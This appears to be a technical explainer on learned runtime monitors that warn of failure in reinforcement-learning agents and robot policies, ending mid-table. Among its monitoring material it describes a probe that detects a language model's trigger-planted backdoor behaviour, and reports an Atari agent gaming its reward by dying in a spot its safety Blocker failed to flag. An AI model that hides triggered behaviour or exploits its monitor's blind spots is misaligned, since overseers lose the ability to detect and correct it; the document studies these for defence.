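# Learned predictors as runtime monitors for unsafe states in reinforcement learning agents

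## Agents, learned monitors and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. Such agents play video games and control robots, and their decisions usually come from a neural network without an explanation. A runtime monitor is a second learned model that runs beside the trained agent and outputs a score or label for its situation, such as what it is doing, how far it has got, or how likely it is to fail. The monitor does not choose the agent's ordinary actions. Engineers want monitors to help them understand an agent and to warn them while there is still time to stop it. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because a monitor can do one of these well and the other badly.

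### The agent and its reward

In *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on eight Super Mario Bros. maps, which serve as the example here. The state is the situation the agent has to respond to, in this case a stack of three screen frames shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The action is one of 12 button combinations. After each action, the game returns a new frame and a reward, which is a number that scores the step, for example positive for progress and negative for dying. An episode is one attempt at a map, from the start until Mario reaches the flag or dies. The policy is the function that chooses an action based on the state. This agent's policy gives a probability to each of the 12 actions and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

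The agent's training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward of 10 that is ten steps away adds only about 3.5 to the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given first action in a state and then follows its policy. A good value function is already low when Mario is in mid-air above a pit, before anything bad has happened, which makes it an obvious candidate for a warning signal. However, it doesn't account for any kind of damage that the reward ignores.

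An actor-critic agent has two networks, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates the value. After each step the training procedure computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the new state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic's estimate, and training makes that action more likely in future; a negative δ makes it less likely. The same error corrects the critic.

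The same terms apply to robots. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. An action is a small movement of the arm or gripper, and an episode is one attempt at lifting the bag. The two cameras do not show where the sweets lie inside the bag, so the robot works from an observation, which is a partial view of the true state. A monitor that uses the same cameras also lacks this information.

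### Learning from demonstrations

The policies that lifted the bag were trained without a reward, through imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through the task and a network learns to reproduce their actions. *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, compares the objectives of imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward, while imitation maximises the log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions, with no term for their outcome.

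Nakamura and colleagues used this to train a bad policy on purpose. They collected 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. The policy copied the motion, and with an open bag it spilled in 11 of 15 runs (73%). A second policy, trained on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its middle, spilled only one sweet in 15 runs.

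Many recent general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to a short sequence of movements. Developers typically train them by imitation, which combines well with reinforcement learning. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) started from a VLA called π0.5. Where it could not already do a task reasonably well, they used demonstrations to raise its success rate to about 40% or more. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot only for completing the task, while a person corrected it early on. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the policy succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on every task.

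A monitor for an actor-critic agent can use the agent's critic, which already estimates how the run will go. A policy trained purely by imitation has no critic, so its monitor needs another signal.

### Monitors, auxiliary tasks and probes

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function that takes the observations and actions so far and returns a number, with larger numbers meaning a larger departure from successful behaviour. The alarm goes off the first time the number exceeds a threshold.

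Auxiliary tasks are an older kind of add-on that looks much like a learned monitor on a diagram. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that researchers train together with the agent to improve the agent's own learning. The classic example is in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), whose agent explored three-dimensional mazes where rewards were rare. From three recent frames, the network predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. This prediction shared the agent's visual layers, so its errors changed those layers too. Together with other tasks, such as learning to change the pixels in a chosen part of the screen, it raised the agent's average maze score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. The reward predictions were used only to shape the agent's internal features, and were not consulted during play.

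An auxiliary task and a monitor can predict the same quantity. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists predicting that an episode is about to end as an auxiliary task, and a monitor might well predict that too. The difference is that training without the auxiliary task produces a different agent, often one that learns more slowly, while removing a monitor leaves the agent unchanged and only takes a readout away from its operator. By this test, the "reasoner" of Guo and colleagues, a third network that labels the purpose of each of Mario's actions, is a monitor, because training it does not change the actor or critic.

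A probe is among the simplest monitors. It is a small model trained to read one quantity from another network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A linear probe computes

ŷ = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations at one layer and a fitting procedure chooses w and b from labelled examples. The probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues attached to π0.5 has about 2,000 parameters. One of the external models they compared it with has four billion. The policy computes its activations anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing.

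### Three meanings of failure

Papers on monitors use "failure" for conditions that have little in common. The mildest is an unfinished task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives the example of an arm that has to put a carrot in a bowl, grasps the carrot correctly and then fails to place it, without harming anything. In a harmful state, the damage has already happened, as when an arm has spilled a bag of sweets on the table. Harm often becomes unavoidable before it is visible, and the point of no return is the moment when it becomes unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues observe that if the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill whether or not it then slows down or turns the bag.

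A simulated task from the same work shows how much these can differ. A robot had to lift a green block that stood between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Its policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for lifting and a penalty for toppling. In 50 runs, it lifted the green block safely in 32 and toppled a red block in the other 18. The researchers also tried several safety filters, monitors that check each proposed action and substitute a safer one when needed. With one of these on a strict setting, the robot toppled a block in 11 runs, completed the task safely in 4, and in the other 35 toppled nothing but did not lift the green block. The filter reduced harmful runs from 18 to 11 but raised the total of harmful or unfinished runs from 18 to 46, so whether it helped depends on what counts as failure.

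One 28-step sequence from this task shows the difference between harm that has happened and harm that can no longer be avoided. A classifier trained to recognise toppled blocks marked only the last step. A second model, trained to recognise states in which toppling had become unavoidable, marked the sequence from step 14 onward, when the robot had pushed the red blocks hard enough that they were bound to fall.

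The second model rests on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let ℓ(s) be a margin that is negative exactly when state s is harmful. The safety value W(s), so called here to keep it apart from the value function, is then

W(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ W(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In words, W(s) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from s onwards if it acts as well as it possibly can. A negative W means that harm will come whatever the robot does. Every harmful state has a negative W, because ℓ(s) is inside the minimum. The states of interest to a monitor are those where ℓ is still positive and W is not.

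W describes the best the robot could do, while the value function describes what its present policy will do. An agent that is running towards a pit and is about to jump too late may have a low value, even though a better jump would still save it. An alarm is useful at that moment because the agent has not yet reached the point of no return. That point also depends on who can take over, because a person with a hand under the bag can rescue a run that the arm alone cannot.

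### Explaining the agent and raising an alarm

A monitor's output can support an explanation of why the agent acts as it does or a prediction that the agent will reach an unsafe state, but the two need different evidence.

A probe can work as an alarm without explaining the behaviour it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, explains that a high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to recover a property. The network may never use that information, and the probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the property. The survey's example of a good detector comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied language models with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. They built a linear detector from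 prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". None of these prompts contained the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the detector still separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, apparently because the two produce such different activations that many directions would divide them. The detector is good enough for an alarm but explains almost nothing about how the behaviour arises.

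A label such as "collecting a coin" may correctly describe Mario's action even when there is a pit two steps ahead. The reasoner of Guo and colleagues uses the difference between the frames before and after an action, so it can label the action only once it is over, which is acceptable for an explanation. Guo and colleagues also suggest that rapid changes between labels are a warning sign of failure, but they illustrate this with only one failed episode. Judging whether these changes would make a usable alarm requires knowing how often they also occur in successful episodes.

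### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor scores each of ten runs by its highest reading during the run. Four runs fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Six succeed, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A false alarm is an alarm in a successful run, and a missed failure is a failed run without an alarm. The number of each depends on the threshold for raising an alarm.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Missed failures | False alarms |
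|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0 of 6 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, and it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The four failures and six successes form 24 pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six successes, the one at 0.6 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The failure therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

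The AUROC does not measure how early a monitor gives its warning. The run that scored 0.9 may have reached that score only after the sweets were on the table, and the AUROC would be the same. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier robot monitors. It compares the time of each alarm with a failure time, the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. The probe built by Bhardwaj and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.909 over whole simulated runs, yet at a false-alarm rate of 5% it had caught only 19% of the failures by the halfway mark. Some of those runs may not have begun to go wrong by then, and telling a slow monitor from a late failure requires a failure time for each run.

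An alarm that comes before the visible failure may still be too late to prevent it. In the block task, the red blocks were down at step 28, but nothing could be done about it after step 14, so an alarm at step 20 would not have helped.

### From a target to a tested warning

Building a monitor starts with choosing what it should predict. A model trained to spot unfinished tasks will flag a robot that is harmlessly stuck, and one trained on pictures of spilled sweets will recognise a spill too late to prevent it. The builder then labels examples and fits a predictor, which may be a probe, a separate network or a critic. If the predictor is meant to explain the agent, someone has to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on the information the predictor reads, for instance by altering that information and observing the agent. If it is meant to raise an alarm, it needs a threshold. This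 is often set by conformal calibration, which uses held-out runs so that a stated error rate holds as long as new runs resemble them. Finally, the builder tests the monitor on fresh runs and checks how long before the point of no return each alarm sounds. Even an early alarm prevents harm only if someone or something can act on it, so ideally a person or a backup policy takes over when it sounds.

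## Choosing what to predict and labelling the data

The target that a builder chooses for a monitor determines what the training labels mean and how much work they take.

### Six possible targets

Suppose a robot spills a bag of sweets at step 100 of a run. If the target is the eventual outcome, steps 50 and 90 both get the label 1. If the target is a spill within the next 20 steps, step 90 gets 1 and step 50 gets 0. If the target is discounted risk with γ = 0.9, step 90 gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and step 50 gets about 0.005.

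| Target | Label for one step | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual outcome | 1 if the run fails, otherwise 0 | One label per run is enough | Gives no date for the failure |
| Failure within k steps | 1 if failure comes in the next k steps | Matches the time that a rescue takes | Needs the time of each failure |
| Discounted risk | γⁿ if harm comes n steps later, 0 if it never comes | Near harm counts more, without a sharp cut-off | Depends on γ and is hard to read as a probability |
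| Progress | Share of the task completed | Successful runs alone can supply the labels | Harm can come while progress looks normal |
| Purpose of the action | A name, such as "collecting a coin" | People can read it | Contains no direct information about danger |
| Cost of a mistake (criticality) | Reward lost if the next few actions are random | A simulator can measure it without human labels | High stakes do not mean that the agent will err |

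*SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, uses the policy's internal features to output a single score for how likely the task is to eventually fail. This makes the data easy to label, but you can't tell from the score whether a failure is two seconds or a minute away.

Failure within k steps suits an alarm better, provided that k is large enough. In the block-lifting task of Nakamura and colleagues, toppling became unavoidable 14 steps before it happened, so a monitor trained with k = 10 would warn too late. Where the point of no return is known, it is better to count the k steps back from there than from the failure itself. Discounted risk removes the need to choose k, and a critic can learn it from one step to the next, as it would a value function, which makes it a natural choice for reinforcement learning agents.

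### One label for a whole run

Most robot datasets record only whether each run succeeded. The easiest way to train a step-by-step monitor on them is to copy that label to every step, as *SAFE* does. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) objects that the robot usually behaves normally at the start of a failed run. Copying the label marks these normal steps as failures, so the alarm can come too early or too late.

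Many of the steps in a failed run can be normal. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, to mark when each failed run began to go wrong on video. On average, this happened 40% of the way through a run for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, two VLAs working on simulated tasks. The share of normal steps was far higher on the physical robot in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure.

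Whether the copied labels are wrong depends on the target. If the target is the run's outcome and half of all runs fail, a perfect forecast at the first step is 0.5, and a model trained on copied labels would learn to predict that given enough data. But researchers often have only a few hundred runs, and a flexible model can then learn accidental features of the failed ones, such as the position of a cup. If the score is instead supposed to show that the robot is failing now, the early labels in failed runs are false.

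Ahmed and colleagues leave the doubtful steps out of training. They use the stages of the task to calculate an onset for each failed attempt. The onset is either the last moment the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful attempts had reached the stage that this one never reaches, whichever is earlier. The alarm is trained on steps after the onset as examples of failure and steps from successful attempts as normal examples, and the rest of the failed attempt is discarded. This works if the stages can be labelled automatically, as they can in a simulator.

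### Finding the failure signal inside a run

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses nothing beyond the one label per run. Its starting assumption is that a failed run contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful run. The detector is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It reads the VLA's internal features and gives each step a failure score between 0 and 1. Training pairs a failed run with a successful one and reduces the loss

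L₁ = max(0, m₁ − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where the margin m₁ is 1. If the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the 0.7 up and the 0.4 down. It doesn't force the harmless early steps of the failed run to look like failures.

L₁ acts only on the peaks, and the peak often comes after the trouble has started. In one example the score began to rise when a book started slipping from the gripper, while the peak came when the robot dropped it. A further loss therefore compares steps within the failed run. It takes the sharpest rise in the score as the onset of failure and asks for higher scores after it than before:

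L₂ = max(0, m₂ − mean score from the onset onwards + mean score before the onset).

In a run with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, the sharpest rise is at the third step, so that step is the onset. The mean score is 0.25 before the onset and 0.65 from the onset on. The difference of 0.4 is 0.1 short of a margin of 0.5, so the loss is 0.1. An onset chosen this way is unreliable until the scores have begun to form a pattern, so the researchers trained with L₁ alone for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data.

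The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Chance is 0.5. The detector reached 0.843 on OpenVLA and 0.888 on π0, averaged over familiar and new tasks. When the researchers copied the run's label to every step and kept the other settings the same, balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 points on OpenVLA and 18.6 on π0. However, the detector beat the better version of *SAFE* by only about 4 points on OpenVLA and 5 on π0. That version also copies the label but gives later steps more weight, so even a rough assumption that failures come late may recover much of the lost accuracy.

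The advantage was larger on a real robot arm running π0.5, where balanced accuracy on new cube tasks was 0.914, against 0.797 for the same version of *SAFE*. *SAFE* did better on the cube tasks used in training, with 0.992 against 0.966.

The method also located the onset well on average. It placed the onset 41.7% of the way through failed OpenVLA runs, compared with 40.1% in the annotations, and 47.0% of the way through failed π0 runs, compared with 47.8%. Single runs could still have large errors that cancel out in the average. But training with the annotated onsets instead made almost no difference on OpenVLA and had mixed effects on π0, which suggests that any such errors mattered little.

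Like the AUROC, balanced accuracy does not measure when an alarm is raised, and Ma and colleagues object that it scores whole runs instead of single steps. The thresholds were also lenient, because the results are averaged over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs.

### Making a few detailed labels go further

Ma and colleagues did label individual frames, but only for 15% of the runs on their training tasks. They first computed rough labels from how much the VLA's successive plans disagreed and how large its planned movements were. After training a detector on these labels, they picked the runs where its predictions were least certain and marked by hand where each began to fail and where the robot recovered, if it did. A successful run can therefore contain steps labelled as failing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* would lower the scores for those steps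 because the run ended well. Someone who wants to know whether to intervene may prefer that, while someone studying what goes wrong would want the failing steps marked.

On new tasks with π0, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.905 for single steps, against 0.766 for the better version of *SAFE*. Choosing the runs to label at random gave 0.783. The rough labels alone gave 0.307, which is worse than chance, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and this makes its successive plans unusually consistent. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the detailed labels brought no gain. The best version of the new detector had 0.665, against 0.677 for the best version of *SAFE*.

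In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for labels by using recordings that robot developers already have. They pre-trained a network on 25 hours of unlabelled video, robot states and commands from 12 tasks. The network had to predict the visual features of a later moment from the current images and the commands in between, work out the commands from the change between two moments, and fill in hidden parts of an image.

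The researchers then built the pre-trained parts into a vision-language model and trained it on labelled episodes from four tasks. The labels marked the current phase, such as picking or placing, as well as failures and completed tasks. After training on 52 episodes, 13 per task, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time. Robometer, an existing model that scores robot videos for progress and success, reached 91.7% after training on 100 episodes.

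Failures were harder to learn than phases. Performance was measured by average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. With 52 episodes, RoboMonitor scored 45.9%, below Robometer's 59.4% and about the same as the vision-language model without the pre-training (46.4%). With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor scored 72.0%, ahead of both. Recordings made for training policies mostly show normal work, which probably explains why the pre-training helped with phases sooner than with failures.

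The vision-language model takes eight moments as input at a time. Training it on the labels for all eight, and penalising inconsistent answers, raised the average precision for failures to 46.4%, from 30.3% when it was trained on the last moment's label alone. Both versions were trained on the same 52 episodes.

The monitor uses only the written instruction and the cameras, so it can run beside any controller. In 40 trials, a real two-armed robot packed reels while a planner chose among its skills. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of them and made no false recovery attempts.

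### Estimating risk without safe examples

A run in which a reinforcement learning agent falls over is clearly unsafe. A run without a fall is less informative, because the same action in the same state might lead to a fall next time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) avoided labelling anything as safe by training a classifier to tell apart state-action pairs from unsafe runs and pairs drawn at random from all runs.

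Let y = 1 mean that a pair leads to an unsafe state. The ideal classifier outputs

F(s,a) = p(s,a | y=1) p(y=1) / [p(s,a | y=1) p(y=1) + p(s,a)].

By Bayes' theorem, p(s,a | y=1) p(y=1) is equal to p(y=1 | s,a) p(s,a). Writing R for the risk p(y=1 | s,a) and cancelling p(s,a) gives F = R / (R + 1), and so

R = F / (1 − F).

Suppose a hopping robot pushes off while leaning far forward 40 times across all its runs, and 30 of those are in runs that end in a fall. This state-action pair appears 30 times among the unsafe examples and 40 times among the random ones, so the classifier should output 30/70, or about 0.43. The formula turns this into a risk of 30/40, or 0.75. A pair that always leads to a fall appears equally often in both groups, which gives F = 0.5 and a risk of 1, so Zhang and Guo cap F at 0.5.

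The comparison also handles the harmless early steps of failed runs. Every run starts with the agent standing upright, so if a tenth of the runs end in a fall, the risk assigned to that starting position is 0.1. This holds only if the unsafe examples are weighted correctly in training. If each batch contained equal numbers of unsafe and random pairs, F / (1 − F) would still rank the pairs correctly but would overstate the risk. The derivation uses all pairs from unsafe runs, but the paper's algorithm stores only the last pair before each violation, so its output is closer to a warning of immediate danger than to the chance of an eventual fall.

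Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots. They ended a training run when the predicted risk rose above 0.9 and subtracted a penalty for risk from the agent's reward. On two robots, the method did better than a leading method that uses a learned model of the environment, and on the other two it did slightly worse. They compared rewards and falls but did not check whether robots with a predicted risk of 0.75 fell in three cases out of four.

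### Where the failures come from

A good policy rarely fails, so its monitor may have few failures to learn from. In simulation, researchers can produce more failures by making the task harder. Ahmed and colleagues found π0.5 so reliable on their simulated tasks that they moved and rotated objects until 30% of attempts failed.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, searched automatically for starting conditions that make an agent fail. They trained agents to park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive along a track. An agent fails many times while it is learning, and the training log contains the starting conditions of each failure. They used this log to train a surrogate model, a classifier that predicts failure from the starting conditions without running the agent. For parking, the conditions include the car's heading and the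 spaces that other cars occupy. The search repeatedly changes the conditions to raise the predicted chance of failure, then runs the agent to check whether it fails.

Out of 100 sets of conditions, the most productive version of the search found on average 27 failures in parking, 4 in walking and 42 in driving. Random conditions produced one failure in each task. Generating many random conditions and keeping those that the classifier rated worst produced 13 failures in parking, 1 in walking and 5 in driving. After further training, the agents could solve the conditions that the search had found, so the failures were due to weaknesses in the agents rather than impossible tasks.

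Only about a quarter of the failures the classifier predicted for parking and driving were real. It would make a bad alarm, but it can still be used in a search because running the agent shows which predictions are wrong.

Failures are far more common in data from a search than in ordinary use, so a monitor trained on that data without correction will overestimate the risk. Its threshold should be set using ordinary runs. The failures a search finds can also resemble one another. A simpler search, which improved one set of conditions at a time, found fewer failures in every task, but they were more varied. These may be more useful for training a monitor that has to recognise many kinds of failure.

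People can also label dangerous actions as they prevent them. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched reinforcement learning agents play three Atari games for about four and a half hours each. The person replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Each decision to block or allow an action became a label for training a classifier, the Blocker, which learned to imitate the person and then took over.

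In Pong the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent could avoid all these catastrophes at the last moment, so the Blocker did not learn from the labels to recognise trouble that starts hundreds of frames earlier.

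An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Label errors too rare to notice at first can therefore matter a great deal when an agent gains from exploiting them.

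Saunders and colleagues also worked out the labour cost:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the human time required was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. It was this short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, they occurred only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of watching.

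### When a time limit looks like danger

Simulated runs usually have a maximum length, and whether reaching it counts as failure depends on the task. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, a parking agent that ran out of time had failed, but a humanoid that was still upright after 300 steps had succeeded. If an engineer trains a danger monitor on the parking labels, a car that is slow to find its space counts the same as one that has hit another vehicle. Recording collisions and timeouts separately avoids this.

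Time limits can also make a monitor look better than it is. In one simulator that Ahmed and colleagues used, failed attempts ran to the limit while successful ones ended sooner, so a monitor could score well just by measuring how long an attempt had lasted. The researchers therefore scored only the opening frames, where length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. On a task in which two arms lift a pot, their monitor scored only 0.58 because most failures came after those frames.

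On their other simulated tasks, they compared the monitor with a clock that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The clock raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor took 10 to 28 steps. Any monitor trained on runs with a time limit needs a similar comparison with a clock.

### Failures that the monitor prevented

A monitor that intervenes changes the data used to train its successor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would fail without intervention. The monitor stops 80 of these before they fail, along with 45 that would have succeeded. The log then contains 20 failures, 855 successes and 125 interrupted runs.

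If an engineer counts the interrupted runs as successes, the failure rate appears to be 2% instead of 10%. Worse, the 80 failures with the clearest warning signs are labelled safe, and a new monitor will learn to ignore those signs. Excluding the interrupted runs is not much better, because it leaves only the 20 failures that the old monitor missed. The data also contain no evidence that the 45 false alarms were false.

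Zhang and Guo's early stopping ends the run when the predicted risk is above 0.9, before the agent takes the action, so nobody finds out whether it would have fallen. In a simulator, the developer can find out by saving the state when the alarm is raised and running a copy without the intervention. This may be too dangerous on a real robot, so the log should at least contain the action that the policy proposed and record the intervention as a separate outcome. Saunders and colleagues counted blocked attempts in this way and found that a trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes.

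Some methods for training robots use a supervisor's interventions as labels. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward whenever an intervention starts. This label is available even when no accident happens. However, it records the supervisor's judgement, so a policy trained on it will also learn to avoid harmless situations that made the supervisor nervous, and a monitor will learn to flag them.

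## Modules that name an action's purpose or report progress

Guo and colleagues' Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner (A2CR) adds a reasoner to agents that play Super Mario. The reasoner assigns each action one of four purposes. It learns from labels that a program computes from the agent's critic and the game frames, so the labels do not have to come from people or recorded failures. They present A2CR both as an explanation of the agent and as an early warning of failure. Two other designs report an agent's progress. One trains the agent to write a short description of its situation, and the other checks the agent's behaviour against rules written by a person.

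### How the reasoner gets its labels

Guo and colleagues assume that every action is rational, and so has a purpose, and that the agent is "lazy", meaning that it leaves familiar surroundings only for a reward. The first assumption is strong for an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) infers purposes from the states an agent is likely to reach next, and does not assume that every action has one. It counts an action as unintentional if it furthers none of the goals under consideration. Reinforcement learning agents often take such actions, possibly because some exploratory behaviour survives from training. A2CR has no such category, so it gives even a pointless action one of its four labels.

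The labelling program measures two things about each action. One is the gain,

G = w(V(s′) − V(s)) + (1 − w)r,

where V is the critic's estimate, r is the reward and w is 0.5. With equal weights, the gain is closely related to the error δ that trains the critic:

2G = r + V(s′) − V(s) = δ + (1 − γ)V(s′).

Since γ is 0.9, twice the gain equals the training error plus a tenth of the new state's value. An action therefore has a high gain if it went better than the critic estimated or led to a state with a high value.

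The other measurement is how much the screen changed. Scrolling can change nearly every pixel even though little is new, so the program first works out how far the picture moved. It uses phase correlation, which starts by expressing each frame as a sum of waves (a Fourier transform). Shifting a picture changes each wave's phase by an amount that depends on the shift, but doesn't change its strength. The program therefore keeps only the phase differences between the frames and transforms them back into an image with a single peak, whose position gives the shift. In Super Mario the vertical shift was always zero.

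The program then lines up the two frames and adds the sizes of three areas: the difference within the part both frames share, the strip that has left the screen, and the strip that has come into view. The size of an area is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, so a strip of bright sky counts as a larger change than a strip of dark wall.

The program compares each number with an average because neither means much alone. It keeps the 1,000 most recent records, draws half of them at random and computes their mean gain and mean state change. A value at or above the corresponding mean counts as high.

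| Label | Gain | State change | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | High | High | Notable progress, such as defeating an opponent |
| Self-improvement | High | Low | A fairly safe reward, such as collecting gold |
| Hovering | Low | Low | Routine actions, repetition or standing still |
| Prospect | Low | High | Exploration or preparation that may pay off later |

Working out a label requires the game's reward. In Kauten's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* (2018), the software that runs the game, the reward combines a term for movement, a penalty when the clock ticks and a penalty of 15 for dying. DI-engine's *gym super mario bros*, a guide to the software, defines the movement term as the change in Mario's horizontal position. Suppose Mario runs three units to the right between clock ticks, so r = 3, and the critic's estimate rises from 25 to 26. The gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 ×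 3 = 2. If the pool averages are 1.2 for gain and 7 for state change, and this step changed the screen by 9, the label is Breakout. The table applies the same averages to other invented cases.

| What happens | Reward | Critic's estimate | Gain | State change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario runs right on flat ground | 3 | 25 → 26 | 2.0 | 9 | Breakout |
| He hits a block and a mushroom appears | 0 | 25 → 28 | 1.5 | 4 | Self-improvement |
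| He runs into a pipe | 0 | 26 → 25 | −0.5 | 3 | Hovering |
| He jumps at a pit that is too wide | 3 | 25 → 15 | −3.5 | 9 | Prospect |
| The same jump, with a critic that misses the pit | 3 | 25 → 25 | 1.5 | 9 | Breakout |

The doomed jump into the pit gets the label Prospect, which an operator would read as preparation for a later benefit. With a worse critic, the same jump counts as notable progress. The critic's errors carry over into the labels, which is a particular problem because a bad critic may also be why the agent is jumping.

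Guo and colleagues fill the pool by running four separate agents, each in its own copy of the game. These agents use the main agent's current policy and critic but do not contribute to training them. The researchers also suggest training the reasoner only after four-fifths of the training is over, because early labels come from a poor critic.

Once trained, the reasoner uses only the difference between frames, not the critic, the reward or the pool. Anything that stays the same on the screen subtracts to zero, so if Mario stands still beside a pit, the pit disappears from the reasoner's input. The critic has more information because it receives the full frames.

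An operator who still has the critic and the reward could compute the label more accurately by running the program. The network is useful where these are missing, or for drawing saliency maps. There is no published figure for how often its predictions match the program's labels. Neither the program nor the network can veto an action, since both label it only afterwards. This delay hardly matters when the agent gets into trouble gradually, but it does when the mistake is a single jump.

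### Purposes on eight maps

Guo and colleagues trained eight agents, one on the first level of each of the game's worlds, for 20 million frames each. Training included a bonus for keeping the policy random. They found that a weight of 0.1 to 0.3 on this bonus helped agents finish the maps, but set it to 0.5 to get more varied behaviour and more failures. Six agents could still complete their maps. The one on World 2 struggled, and the one on World 8 kept failing just before the end.

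Their saliency maps use Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the screen that raise the reasoner's score for a given purpose. In one frame, the reasoner classified the action as Breakout and the map highlighted a mushroom. An older method, which disturbs parts of the image and measures the effect on the agent, also highlighted a cloud. In two other examples, the maps for Hovering covered broader areas, which the researchers consider fitting for aimless behaviour.

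The maps are easier to read, but Grad-CAM was applied to the reasoner, which has its own layers and plays no part in choosing actions. Its map shows which pixels led to the label "Breakout", but the policy may have pressed the jump button because of something else. The cloud looks like a mistake to a person, but it may affect the policy. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment on the agent, and the only evidence here is selected pictures.

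The researchers also measured how the labels change when the agent behaves more randomly. They added 0.001 to the probability of each of the 12 actions, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeated this up to 19 times. At the highest level of randomness, roughly a fifth of the agent's actions are in effect random button presses. They ran 100 episodes per level on every map. The table gives the average share of two labels with no added randomness and at the highest level.

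| Map | Completed in training | Breakout | Hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Yes | 81% → 56% | 4% → 23% |
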